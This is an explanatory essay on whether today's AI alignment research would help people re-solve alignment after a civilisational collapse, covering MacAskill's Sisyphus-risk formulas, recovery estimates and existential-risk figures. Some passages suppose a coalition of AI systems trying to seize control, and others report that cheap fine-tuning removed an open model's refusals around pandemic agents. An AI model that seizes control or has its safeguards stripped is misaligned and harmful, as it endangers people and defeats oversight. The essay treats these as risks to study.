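# Would alignment work done before a civilisational collapse help if humanity had to solve alignment again?

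## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. People who work on it usually focus on the first time anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. After a collapse of civilisation, humanity might have to solve alignment again. The literature on whether alignment work done now would help then is small and consists mostly of forum essays and the comments under them.

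Suppose engineers build a superintelligence and align it. Some years later, a war or a pandemic kills most people, and the chip factories, power stations and data centres that kept the system running fall into ruin. The survivors live by farming. Their descendants rebuild industry and then computers, and two hundred years after the collapse a laboratory is again close to building a superintelligence, which its staff will have to align. The alignment research of the 2020s might not help them. There may be no copy left, or the surviving copy may describe machines quite unlike the ones in the laboratory. The staff might also read and understand the research but find nothing in it that they had not already worked out.

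### A danger that humanity passes through once

The worst outcomes of failing to align superintelligence are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished them from other catastrophes because humanity cannot recover from them. A superintelligence that permanently took power would cause an existential catastrophe even if it left people alive. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in a forum comment that the human species survives in most futures where AI disempowers humanity. The survivors would get no second try at alignment, because they would no longer control the decision.

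The time of perils is the period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. Pablo's *Time of perils*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), describes it as a hypothetical period of unusually high existential risk, and calls the view that we are living in it the "time of perils hypothesis". Existential security is the condition that would follow, in which the remaining risk is very low and stays low. *Charting the precipice*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, describes the usual picture, in which risk is high now and will fall to very low levels if humanity survives. In this picture, humanity goes through the time of perils only once.

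The wiki entry reproduces a list by the researcher Carl Shulman of reasons why the risk would fall and stay low. Wealth and technology would protect people against natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological threats, and advanced technology would let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter. Production would become local, so broken supply chains could be rebuilt. Settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and advanced technology would make policies durable, for instance through AI systems that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Shulman thinks these changes will quite likely bring the risk close to zero within a few centuries.

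Aligned AI is one of the seven items on that list, and most of the others have to be built. A society could have an aligned superintelligence for decades and still lack half of the list. Bostrom described a faster version of the same idea as a view one might hold. In this version, humanity is in a critical phase, and its prospects would improve enormously once it had survived both the creation of superintelligence and the immediate aftermath, because superintelligent foresight would then guide it.

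The picture also divides futures into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise this division in *Beyond existential risk*, arguing that people can also shape the long-term future substantially in ways other than reducing existential risk, such as through the values and institutions that become locked in. A collapse could change those values and institutions even if the survivors' descendants align their AI perfectly. The risk of existential catastrophe is therefore only a partial measure of the harm a collapse would do, though nearly all the arguments about repeated attempts are framed in terms of it.

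### Repetition before the AI debate

Philosophers considered collapse and recovery long before the question of aligning AI twice arose. In 1984 Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He held that the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all future lives. By that reasoning, a collapse that people recover from is a delay. Bostrom also called a global breakdown of civilisation a potentially recoverable setback, but added that in moral and practical terms we should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad.

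Bostrom then made an exception for collapses that belong to a repeating pattern, which he wrote could matter in the larger story. He made "recurrent collapse" one of four families of futures, alongside extinction, a permanent plateau and "posthumanity" (a level of technology or wealth that radically changes the human condition). He reasoned that every collapse in the historical record was local, and other advanced societies carried on. If nobody can ever rebuild after a global collapse, it is an existential disaster, but he found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would have that effect and still spare the species. If people do rebuild, the new civilisation either avoids collapse or collapses again. If it keeps collapsing, either one of the collapses is eventually fatal or the cycle goes on for ever.

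Bostrom thought the endless cycle unlikely. Its cause would have to be something that no advanced civilisation could learn to counteract, but that was never strong enough to drive humanity extinct. Also, if each cycle has some chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or a breakout to a higher level, the pattern will eventually end with probability one, unless that chance shrinks towards zero quickly enough. With an invented chance of 10 percent per cycle, the probability that the pattern survives 50 cycles is 0.9 to the power 50, or about half a percent.

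None of this counts against a single repeat, which is all that the case of the rebuilt laboratory requires. The case also differs from Bostrom's recurrent collapse in that the laboratory's predecessors had already built a superintelligence, whereas his civilisations fall before they get beyond the human condition. Bostrom did allow for something similar elsewhere in the paper, noting that a posthuman civilisation might later revert to a human condition and that the yearly chance of this would probably decline over time.

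### How far back a setback must go

MacAskill connected collapse to alignment in an essay he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 December 2025. (Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, lists him on its profile page *William MacAskill* as a senior research fellow there and a former associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford.) In his scenario, as in the opening case, a society survives the arrival of superintelligence, loses the technology in a catastrophe, and has to go through the time of perils again. He called the extra existential risk from this possibility Sisyphus risk, after the figure in Greek myth who must repeatedly push the same boulder uphill, and gave a short formula for its size.

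The essay is the main source for much of the debate, but it is a draft. MacAskill was presenting it at a Forethought progress meeting and posted it online so that the comments he would normally collect in a shared document would be public. It was also an experiment in writing with AI. He says he used AI instead of himself wherever he could and went from the basic idea to the draft in about a day. Many of the percentages are only suppositions to show how the model behaves. The online comments served as partial peer review and led to better definitions.

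One reader noticed, for instance, that the first passage in the essay's model ended at existential security, while much of the text was about catastrophes after "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), which is a far lower bar. MacAskill agreed. He replied that the first passage should end when people have solved alignment even for superintelligence, which he thought would come before reasonably good global governance. In a further reply, a commenter doubted this order and thought it an open question which of the two to aim for first. The order matters because the kind of setback MacAskill discusses has to fall between aligned superintelligence and existential security. If good governance were already in place when the first superintelligence arrived, that interval might be short.

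MacAskill defined a catastrophic setback as a catastrophe that returns civilisation to the technological level of at least 100 years earlier, but commenters disputed that threshold. One suggested that losing ten years might be enough to make humanity repeat much of the time of perils, and that catastrophes of that size are more likely. The commenter added that with so short a loss, one has to ask exactly how the world has gone backwards. Another participant agreed that shorter setbacks matter, but pointed out that a 100-year setback can also be too short. If the catastrophe comes more than a century after people first align a superintelligence, losing 100 years still leaves them with an aligned superintelligence, so they don't have to solve alignment again. The same participant proposed that a simple model could define a catastrophic setback as one that takes a society from having aligned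 superintelligence to no longer having it.

That definition is closer, but it has two problems. It excludes collapses that happen before anyone has built a superintelligence. It also includes a case that it probably should not, in which every running copy is gone but a stored copy and a few chip factories survive, so engineers restart the old system within a few years. From here on, a catastrophic setback, or collapse, means a catastrophe short of extinction that sets technology back so far that people must develop advanced AI again. This definition no longer depends on a number of years. It can include a sudden war or a slow decline like the one MacAskill also imagined, in which a ban on advanced AI and centuries of low birth rates leave a population too small and too poor to make advanced chips.

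A definition without a threshold makes estimates harder to compare. Somebody who gives a 10 percent chance of losing a century of technology should give at least that for losing ten years or more. Ten years after a collapse, some of the researchers may be alive and their books may still be available, but after two hundred years neither is a safe assumption. A lower threshold therefore tends to raise estimates of both the risk of collapse and the knowledge that would survive it, and either estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold its author used.

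### Before, during and after the first attempt

The first attempt is the first time humanity builds superintelligence and must align it, and the second attempt is the next time. A collapse can come before, during or after the first attempt.

If the collapse comes before anyone builds a superintelligence, there is no superintelligence to lose, only unfinished research and the AI systems of the day. The attempt people make after recovering is then strictly humanity's first, but "later attempt" covers it as well as a true second attempt. MacAskill's basic model leaves such collapses out, though they matter a great deal to anyone who expects the first attempt to go badly. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. If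 they are right, and that catastrophe is an existential one, few histories contain an aligned superintelligence that a later war could destroy. In most of the histories where people rebuild and face the problem after a collapse, the collapse came before anyone had built a superintelligence.

A collapse during the first attempt might look like another of MacAskill's examples, in which a coalition of AI systems tries to seize control, people or aligned AI systems stop it, and the fight brings down the electricity grid and much else. The survivors would then inherit the record of a failure, along with methods that had worked on some systems but not on others. MacAskill conceded in the comments that his model treats alignment as either solved or unsolved for simplicity, but said that a collapse with the problem half solved would still be a very big deal, for similar reasons.

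In the third case, described at the start, the first attempt has succeeded and at least one set of methods has worked on a real superintelligence, so any surviving records are worth more. Calculating how the value of present work changes between these cases requires the other quantities.

### Four questions in one

"Would today's alignment work help?" runs together several things that can come out differently.

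1. Does a later attempt happen at all? People have to survive, rebuild an industrial economy and choose to build superintelligence. If they never do, preserved alignment research has nothing to act on.
2. Does the knowledge survive? Papers and code are one part of it. Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a trained AI system, are another. A third is tacit knowledge, the skill that practitioners have but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. These can perish separately: a vault may keep the weights when no machine is left to run them.
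3. Is it still useful? That depends on how closely the later AI resembles the AI that the research was about.
4. Would the later researchers have found it anyway? A commenter on MacAskill's essay asked for this to be kept apart from the question of survival. An insight that they would have reached in time by themselves saves them some effort, but it does not make their attempt safer.

The answers to the last three questions determine the carry-over, τ (tau). This is the share of the risk reduction from present alignment work that also applies to an attempt at alignment after a collapse.

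τ = (reduction in risk at the later attempt) ÷ (reduction in risk at the attempt the work was meant for)

If present work lowers the chance of existential catastrophe from 10 percent to 8 at the attempt it was meant for, and would lower it from 10 percent to 9.5 at an attempt after a collapse, then τ is 0.5 divided by 2, or 0.25. These figures and the next ones are invented. Suppose the knowledge has an even chance of reaching the later researchers, half of it still applies to their machines, and they would have found half of the applicable part unaided. Multiplying the three halves gives, as a first approximation, a τ of one eighth, which is rather low even though each answer sounds fairly hopeful.

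The three answers probably depend on one another, and simply multiplying them is valid only if they don't. The more the later AI resembles today's, the more of the old research applies to it. But people who have learned to build such similar systems are also more likely to have found the methods for aligning them themselves.

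## Whether there would be a second attempt at all

A second attempt would happen only if a catastrophe destroyed advanced technology without killing everyone, and the survivors' descendants rebuilt enough industry to make AI again. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is once superintelligence exists. MacAskill assumes a 10 percent chance in his worked examples but doesn't derive the figure. Researchers have studied recovery more closely, although their estimates also depend on a few guesses about history.

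### Four routes to a collapse

MacAskill describes four kinds of catastrophe that could follow aligned superintelligence, beginning with engineered pandemics. He thinks the chance that such a pandemic drives humanity extinct this century might be around a few percent, and that one that kills a very large part of the population is substantially more likely. Even the worst pathogen would not easily reach remote islanders, Antarctic researchers and submarine crews, and a few people may have genetic resistance. So in the typical worst case, society collapses but some people survive.

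The danger could outlast the arrival of superintelligence because AI may let many people design pathogens well before anyone can protect a whole society against them. This assumption about timing is the weakest step in the argument, since AI would also improve vaccines and detection, and it isn't clear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. A pandemic would also leave factories, machines and libraries intact, so to set technology back a long way it would have to kill so many specialists that the survivors couldn't keep the machines running or train replacements in time.

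A full-scale nuclear war could kill billions of people, directly and through famine in a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight that crops need. MacAskill thinks extinction is unlikely here too, because New Zealand, parts of South America and some islands would probably escape direct strikes and the worst of the cold. He is more worried about a war that kills at least 90 percent of people, especially if an AI-driven arms race has expanded the arsenals first. Stephen Clare and Rani Martin studied deaths in past wars and, according to van der Merwe and Stafforini's newsletter *Future Matters*, found no strong reason in history to rule out a war severe enough to threaten human extinction.

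The regions that make extinction unlikely could also keep some industry going, which is the difficulty with this route. New Zealand would still have its power stations and universities after a war in the northern hemisphere. This route would require the country to lose them slowly, probably because it could no longer import chips and machine parts. It is hard to say whether that would set its technology back a century or only a few decades.

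A failed AI takeover could do similar damage through nuclear exchanges, cyberattacks on infrastructure or the destruction of the electricity grid. For this to cause a collapse that people survive, the AI systems must be strong enough to wreck industry around the world but too weak to win. This scenario is also hard to reconcile with a successful first attempt at alignment, because if a powerful coalition of AI systems is trying to seize control, somebody has failed to align it. It is most plausible if some developers know how to align a superintelligence and others don't know how or don't bother.

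The slowest route is the gradual decline under a ban on AI, which MacAskill calls a "Butlerian backlash", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In this scenario, close calls with AI lead to a religious or ideological movement that gets AI banned. Low birth rates shrink the population over the following centuries, key industries shut down and centres of learning decline. By 2400, a few hundred million people live in low-tech states. The population eventually grows again, and its descendants have to develop AI from scratch.

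The scenario is demanding because both the ban and the low birth rates must last for centuries. A commenter on the essay doubted that the low birth rates would last, because groups that have many children will tend to replace groups that stop having them. This is a good argument against a permanent decline, but a weaker one against a dip of two or three centuries, which is all the scenario requires. The groups that grow fastest may also have no interest in keeping chip factories open. The ban seems more fragile. It would have to hold in every country able to build advanced AI, and a government that broke it could gain a large advantage over the others.

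These routes do not include climate change. One commenter argued that a superintelligence would almost certainly solve it, so a collapse caused by climate change would generally come before the first attempt. The commenter was less sure about nuclear weapons, since several hostile powers might still have them after superintelligence arrives.

### Would an aligned superintelligence prevent it?

The main objection to all four routes is that people with an aligned superintelligence would use it to stop pandemics and wars. On this view, the first attempt ends either in disaster or in lasting safety, so a later collapse is very unlikely.

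MacAskill replies that this assumes too fast and too complete a transition. Several rival powers might each control a superintelligence. Governments might deploy the systems slowly and unevenly, and use them against each other. AI could improve the surveillance of new diseases but also make biological weapons cheaper, or make a military crisis escalate faster. He concludes that the first few decades could still contain very large mistakes. One commenter observed that the essay states this point clearly but doesn't argue for it much. Another replied with a guess that the opposite assumption comes partly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, whose first approach was to create a superintelligent sovereign, which would have dealt with the other risks if it had gone right.

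How much MacAskill's reply matters depends on how long superintelligence exists without yet protecting everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a catastrophic setback during that period is half a percent a year. The total risk is then 2.5 percent over five years, 9.5 percent over twenty and 22 percent over fifty. The 10 percent MacAskill supposes would correspond to about two decades.

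Another commenter thought 10 percent was too high for pandemics, because robots and AI systems don't catch diseases. They also don't need farms, only mines and a source of energy, and a handful of systems could preserve the practical expertise of nearly every field. A pandemic that killed most people would leave this workforce intact, so it would probably cause a setback only if it struck before robots reach human level.

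This seems to me the best argument against the pandemic route, but it does much less against the others.

A nuclear war can destroy power stations and chip factories along with people, and a hostile AI coalition would attack the machines that the survivors rely on. Under a ban, people switch the machines off. Even in a pandemic, robots would have to run mines, power plants and chip factories without human help. Superintelligent software might exist for some years before there are enough robots to do this.

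Settlements in space would offer a different kind of protection. If they were too far apart for a disaster in one to reach another, civilisation would end only if each settlement collapsed separately. With three such settlements and an invented 10 percent chance of collapse for each, the chance that all three collapse is one in a thousand. Commenters replied that a robustly interplanetary civilisation might take a long time to build even with advanced AI. One estimated that civilisation could double its energy use about 40 times before it had to expand beyond the solar system, which might take decades even with explosive industrial growth. Settlements within the solar system could come much sooner, but they would be less isolated, and a war between superintelligent powers might reach all of them.

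A single AI that everyone trusted to overrule governments would prevent most of the possible setbacks. MacAskill accepts this as one possible outcome, but argues only that a world with fewer independent powers has fewer ways to suffer a setback. One commenter warned that getting there could be dangerous, because nuclear-armed states might strike first if a rival seemed about to gain permanent control, even if their leaders expected the rival's AI to be benevolent.

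### Dangerous technologies in an aligned world

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute gives a fuller reason to expect danger after alignment succeeds. He thinks people worry too much about losing control of artificial superintelligence (ASI) and too little about the power it gives whoever controls it. His central idea is the "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of it. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that there are such recipes still to be discovered.

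Nielsen starts from the claim that deep knowledge of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials and computers, and also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would speed up all discovery, so it might find in a few years a dangerous technology that people would otherwise have found centuries later or never. It would also reduce the skill and money a small group needs to use such a technology. His main example is a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and passes between people without symptoms. Nobody knows whether such a virus is possible, but researchers in the 2000s accidentally engineered a strain of mousepox that killed all the vaccinated mice it infected.

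Developers can train their AI to refuse requests for such a virus. Nielsen thinks these restrictions won't last, because armies, open-source groups and others will want systems without them, and because removing them is cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful in generating pandemic agents. An AI aligned to do what its user intends will also help a user who intends harm, unless its makers have instructed it otherwise. Nielsen adds that several parties will build superintelligence, and some of their aims will conflict, unless one organisation comes to dominate the rest.

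Nielsen takes seriously the reply that safety develops alongside capability. Governments responded to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol, and people usually fix the problems of a new technology as they appear. He also imagines someone in 5000 BCE hearing that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. Widespread destruction would have seemed inevitable to that person, but law and government improved. Nielsen answers that this worked when change was slow enough for institutions to adapt, and that they may not have time to adapt to superintelligence.

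The argument supports MacAskill's claim that a world with aligned AI can still collapse, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. Nielsen concedes that nobody has yet found a recipe for ruin, and that his case depends partly on toy models. A recipe that killed everyone would leave no one to make a second attempt. Nielsen further claims that alignment research brings dangerous capabilities closer. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers made ChatGPT polite enough to sell, which helped set off a race to build stronger systems. If he is right, research that makes the first attempt safer could also make a second one more likely to be necessary.

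### Estimates of recovery

For there to be a second attempt, the survivors of the collapse must first avoid dying out. Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, and called her work a first step toward understanding the threat. She left out slower paths to extinction, such as a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation.

MacAskill puts the chance that people would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95 percent, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9 percent of them and left 8 million alive. He gives this as a personal judgement and refers to his book *What We Owe the Future* for the argument. Rodriguez shows how to arrive at a figure like this in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, a draft from 2019 and 2020. She considers a pessimistic case in which the survivors return to hunting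 and gathering. Many setbacks would be far less severe.

Rodriguez expects farming to return quickly if the climate allows, because people invented it independently in several places within a few thousand years of one another, after the climate stabilised at the end of the last glacial period. Industry would be harder to regain. The industrial revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and then spread so fast that no other region had time to make its own. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, colonial wealth and a culture of invention. With only one case to use, Rodriguez chose 10,000 years as her average for the time from farming to industry. Her pessimistic alternative is 90,000 years, which assumes that Britain was lucky and that only one rerun of history in ten would have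 industrialised as early.

She then guessed how much the remains of the old civilisation would speed things up:

- Natural resources and leftover machines together would change the speed of recovery by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5.
- Knowledge from books would multiply it by 1.1 to 2.
- Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine, would multiply it by 1.1 to 3.
- Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method, would multiply it by 5 to 10.
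- Hostility to technology would slow it slightly, by a factor of 0.9 to 1.

Multiplying the low ends gives 2.7 and multiplying the high ends gives 90, which matches her conclusion that recovery would be about 3 to 90 times faster than the first industrialisation. Most of the gain comes from institutions and values, a factor she calls very speculative. Without it, the range would be about 0.5 to 9, so recovery could take longer than the first industrialisation did.

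Her grid compares these recovery times with the time humanity has before a natural catastrophe destroys it. Each cell gives the chance that humanity recovers first.

| Natural limit and its average frequency | Farming and industry both take as long as before (about 300,000 years) | Farming returns quickly, industry takes as long as before (500–30,000 years) | Faster recovery, best guess (100–3,700 years) | Faster recovery, pessimistic guess (1,000–33,000 years) |
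|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, once in 14,000 years | 4.5% | 58% | 81–99% | 32–93% |
| Extinction, once in 870,000 years | 74% | 99% | 99.6–99.99% | 97–99.9% |
| End of the biosphere, in about 1 billion years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One formula reproduces nearly all of these figures. If natural extinction comes once in N years on average and recovery takes T years on average, the chance that recovery comes first is N ÷ (N + T). For example, if N is 14,000 and T is 10,000, that chance is 58 percent.

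Rodriguez's overall range, 97 to 99.99 percent, comes from the middle row, which uses the long survival of the genus *Homo*. The top row uses only the survival of *Homo sapiens*, and its chances are far lower. That row is deliberately harsh, because one in 14,000 is an upper limit on the yearly risk. According to the 2019 study she took it from, the true risk is likely below one in 87,000 per year. Using that rate in the formula with a recovery time of 33,000 years gives about 73 percent, still well below 97.

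A deeper problem is that the formula assumes people always recover eventually if nothing kills them first, which is why the bottom row is 100 percent throughout. It also counts only natural threats, although the survivors might inherit engineered diseases or working weapons. When Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after writing it, she added that she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of extreme climate change. Warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. She gave no new percentage, and her grid can't account for an obstacle that might prevent recovery permanently.

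Commenters on Rodriguez's draft thought her timescales might be too long or too short. One estimated that people could go from hunting and gathering to industry in about 200 years, taking 100 years to reach something like ancient Athens and 100 more to copy the machines and diagrams left behind. This commenter thought that invention had taken most of the time in real history, and that rulers who knew aircraft were possible would pay for the research. Another worried that expensive fuel and minerals could keep economic growth below population growth, so that people stayed poor however long they waited. The timescale matters for alignment because a record that lasts 200 years may not last 30,000.

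Little research on recovery seems to have been published in the last two years. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* describes a paper led by Celia Blanco on how technological civilisations collapse and recover. The article presents such work as a sort of thought experiment, because many of the variables are far beyond present knowledge. It gives little reason to replace Rodriguez's number with a new one.

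### Industry without coal

Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the most accessible coal and oil. Making steel, brick and cement takes a lot of heat. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge: How to Rebuild Our World from Scratch*, looked at what survivors could use instead of these fuels, and Rodriguez draws heavily on his book.

The main substitute for coal is charcoal, made by heating wood with little air. It burns hotter than coal and pollutes less, and forests can grow back. Coal replaced it largely because coal was easier to get than timber. Survivors could also melt down scrap metal from abandoned cities before they had to smelt ore, and drive generators with wind and water. None of these methods needs fossil fuel or more than a modest workshop.

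A recovering society would have trouble supplying enough energy, though. Rodriguez reports that a traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The average European lifestyle takes about 40,000, so one windmill supports little more than one person at that standard. Making charcoal also takes land that a growing population may want for food. Dartnell himself has called an industrial revolution without coal very difficult at the least. Rodriguez is more hopeful, and guesses that leftover machines would probably outweigh the loss of natural resources. She thought the resources might suffice for one recovery or even a few, but was much less sure about many.

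The favourable estimates are also less independent than they look. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's work, and Rodriguez thanks MacAskill for guidance on the larger project. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement among three separate teams.

People who had regained industry would still be some way from building superintelligence. One commenter took Rodriguez's "recovery" to mean reaching roughly the technology of 1945. A society at that level would have steel and radio, but it would need to develop advanced chips and generate enough electricity to run many of them.

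The later society would also have to choose to build advanced AI. Rodriguez doubts that survivors would reject technology for good, because every group would have to refuse it, and enforcing that would itself take advanced weapons and surveillance. Her argument is about technology in general, and a ban on superintelligence alone would be easier to keep, since a country can have hospitals, railways and ordinary computers without it. Even so, the ban would have to last as long as anyone was able to break it.

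## How repeated attempts add to the total risk

A second attempt adds to the total risk only if the first one succeeds, a collapse follows and the second one fails. MacAskill multiplies the probabilities of these events and, with the numbers he assumes, gets about one percentage point. Other estimates of the risk from repeated collapse are much larger or smaller, mostly because people disagree about how often civilisation collapses and how good its chances are afterwards.

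### One setback

Let p be the probability that the first attempt ends in existential catastrophe. If it doesn't, q is the probability that a catastrophic setback follows, and p₂ is the probability that the second attempt then ends in existential catastrophe. The first attempt goes well with probability 1 − p, so

total risk = p + (1 − p) · q · p₂

The second term is Sisyphus risk. If all three probabilities are 10 percent, it equals 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9 percentage points, which raises the total risk from 10 to 10.9 percent. When p is small and both attempts are equally dangerous, the total is close to p(1 + q), so a 10 percent chance of a setback raises the risk by about a tenth.

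The two attempts may not be equally dangerous. In another of MacAskill's examples, the first has a 5 percent risk and the second a 20 percent risk. If q is again 10 percent, Sisyphus risk is 1.9 percentage points, nearly two-fifths of the risk from the first attempt.

The formula also assumes that civilisation recovers. Suppose instead that the survivors' descendants rebuild with probability s. If they never do, the setback was itself an existential catastrophe, so the second term becomes (1 − p) · q · (1 − s + s · p₂). MacAskill puts s well above 95 percent. If s is 95 percent and the other probabilities are each 10 percent, the extra risk is 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.9. A 5 percent chance that nobody rebuilds would therefore add about half as much risk as the second attempt, so Rodriguez's doubts about recovery affect this calculation more than one might expect.

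MacAskill applies the formula to rough estimates of existential risk over 100 years from *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the total risk at 1 in 6, with a risk of about 10 percent from AI, 3.3 percent from engineered pandemics, and 0.1 percent each from nuclear war and climate change. If p and p₂ are both 1 in 6 and q is 10 percent, Sisyphus risk is about 1.4 percentage points and the total risk is about 18 percent.

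The change is greater for individual causes. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of superintelligence causes a setback, and a 10 percent risk at the second attempt. Nuclear war then adds 0.5 points indirectly, and its share of existential risk rises from 0.1 percent to 0.6. In the same way, a 10 percent chance of a setback from a pandemic would add one point to Ord's 3.3 percent. (MacAskill leaves out the factor 1 − p here, which would lower both additions slightly.)

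These examples are inconsistent if read as a single forecast. Pandemics at 10 percent and nuclear war at 5 percent already give a q of nearly 15 percent, before counting failed AI takeovers or slow decline, while the general example allows 10 percent for all causes combined. The half percentage point attributed to nuclear war could also be counted twice. If the second attempt fails, the immediate cause will probably be AI, but the risk is attributed to the war because the war made a second attempt necessary. A total of risks by cause would double-count that half point if it also included it under AI.

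### What Ord's figures already include

Adding Sisyphus risk to Ord's numbers would count it twice if they already include it. As MacAskill understands them, the estimates focus mainly on direct outcomes similar to extinction. Sasha Cooper, a forum author who writes as Arepo, had earlier drawn a similar conclusion from the figures. Ord rates the existential risk from nuclear war far below the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. Cooper reasoned that Ord presumably doesn't think nuclear catastrophes are so much less likely than the other two kinds, which suggests that Ord's figures mostly measure extinction.

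Ord's 0.1 percent for nuclear war is an estimate of existential catastrophe, so it should already include wars from which humanity never recovers and leave out collapses that people do recover from, even if they then face a 10 percent risk again. The later failure might also come centuries after the collapse, outside the 100 years that the estimates cover. Ord's figures therefore probably omit most Sisyphus risk, but they partly overlap with the extra term for failed recovery.

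Using 1 in 6 for p is a simplification because Ord's estimate covers a century, whereas p covers the first attempt, which could end in 2035 or continue past 2126.

### Any number of setbacks

A civilisation that collapses once can collapse again. In an appendix, MacAskill extends the model by supposing that p and q are the same each time. Each attempt has three possible endings:

- existential catastrophe, with probability p
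- a setback, with probability (1 − p)q
- existential security, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q)

Let E be the probability that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe, counted from the start of an attempt. After a setback, people are back at the start of an attempt, so the probability from there is E again:

E = p + (1 − p)q · E

Collecting the terms in E gives

E = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)q)

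The expected number of attempts, A, follows in the same way. The first attempt always happens, and with probability (1 − p)q it ends in a setback, after which another A attempts are expected. So A = 1 + (1 − p)q · A, which gives A = 1 ÷ (1 − (1 − p)q). Therefore E = p · A, meaning that the eventual risk is the risk per attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts.

If p and q are both 10 percent, E is 10.99 percent, compared with 10.9 percent in the model with one setback. Further cycles add little at these values because a second setback requires two unlikely events. If q is 50 percent and p is still 10 percent, the expected number of attempts is 1.8 and the eventual risk is 18 percent. As q approaches 1, E also approaches 1, even if p is small, because humanity will eventually fail if it keeps repeating a dangerous attempt. This is Bostrom's argument that an endless cycle is unlikely,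 with a separate probability for each of the two ways out of the cycle.

Holding p and q constant simplifies the algebra, but it assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. A society that has collapsed twice may have learned something, or may have fewer resources left.

### Preventing failures or preventing collapses

Someone with limited money could try to lower p, for instance through alignment research, or q, through work on pandemics and nuclear war. To compare them, MacAskill asks how much E falls when either one falls by a small amount. Write D for the denominator 1 − (1 − p)q. Differentiating E with respect to each variable gives

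- for p: (1 − q) ÷ D²
- for q: p(1 − p) ÷ D²

The common factor cancels, so a small cut in q does more than an equal cut in p only if

p(1 − p) > 1 − q

The left side peaks at a quarter, when p is 50 percent. Cutting q by a point can therefore be worth more than cutting p by a point only if q is above 75 percent. If p is 10 percent, q must be above 91 percent. A few cells from MacAskill's table show how many times more a one-point cut in p is worth than the same cut in q.

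| Risk per attempt (p) | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.0 | 18.9 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 10.6 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 5.1 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 10.6 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The rows for 10 and 90 percent are the same because p(1 − p) has the same value for both. If p is low, a second attempt will probably go well, so avoiding it gains little. If p is very high, few civilisations get through the first attempt, so there are few later collapses to prevent. Preventing setbacks is worth most when p is between these extremes.

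MacAskill doesn't conclude that work on q is pointless. When p is between about 11 and 89 percent, cutting q is worth at least a tenth as much as cutting p by the same amount, however small q is, so a project to cut q would make up the difference if it were ten times cheaper. The algebra leaves out costs, which could reverse the ranking. It also assumes that a cut in p applies to every attempt, which for alignment research means a carry-over of 1.

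A commenter on the essay questioned the use of equal percentage-point reductions in risk. Deflecting an asteroid might remove a fixed amount of risk, but doubling the resources for alignment research seems more likely to remove some proportion of it. A one-point cut is a modest improvement when the risk is 10 percent, but requires solving the problem completely when the risk is 1 percent.

The comparison can be redone for proportional cuts by multiplying each derivative by the variable itself. A small proportional cut in p then lowers E in proportion to p(1 − q), and the same proportional cut in q lowers it in proportion to q · p(1 − p). After dividing both by p, cutting q does more if q(1 − p) > 1 − q, which rearranges to

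q > 1 ÷ (2 − p)

This threshold is much lower than MacAskill's, at 53 percent when p is 10 percent and 67 percent when p is 50 percent. But measuring in proportions favours work on whichever risk is larger, and on the figures MacAskill supposes, q isn't larger than p. When both are 10 percent, cutting either by a tenth is the same as cutting it by one percentage point, so preventing failures still reduces the total risk ten times as much as preventing setbacks. When q is 5 percent and p is 10 percent, preventing failures does about 21 times as much if the cuts are proportional, compared with 10.6 times if they are equal in percentage points.

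### Cooper's linked states

Cooper, who had modelled repeated collapse before MacAskill wrote his essay, thought researchers asked too narrow a question when they asked whether people would recover. Someone who cares about the very long term wants to know whether humanity eventually reaches lasting safety, possibly after several collapses. A civilisation could regain today's technology ten times without ever reaching lasting safety.

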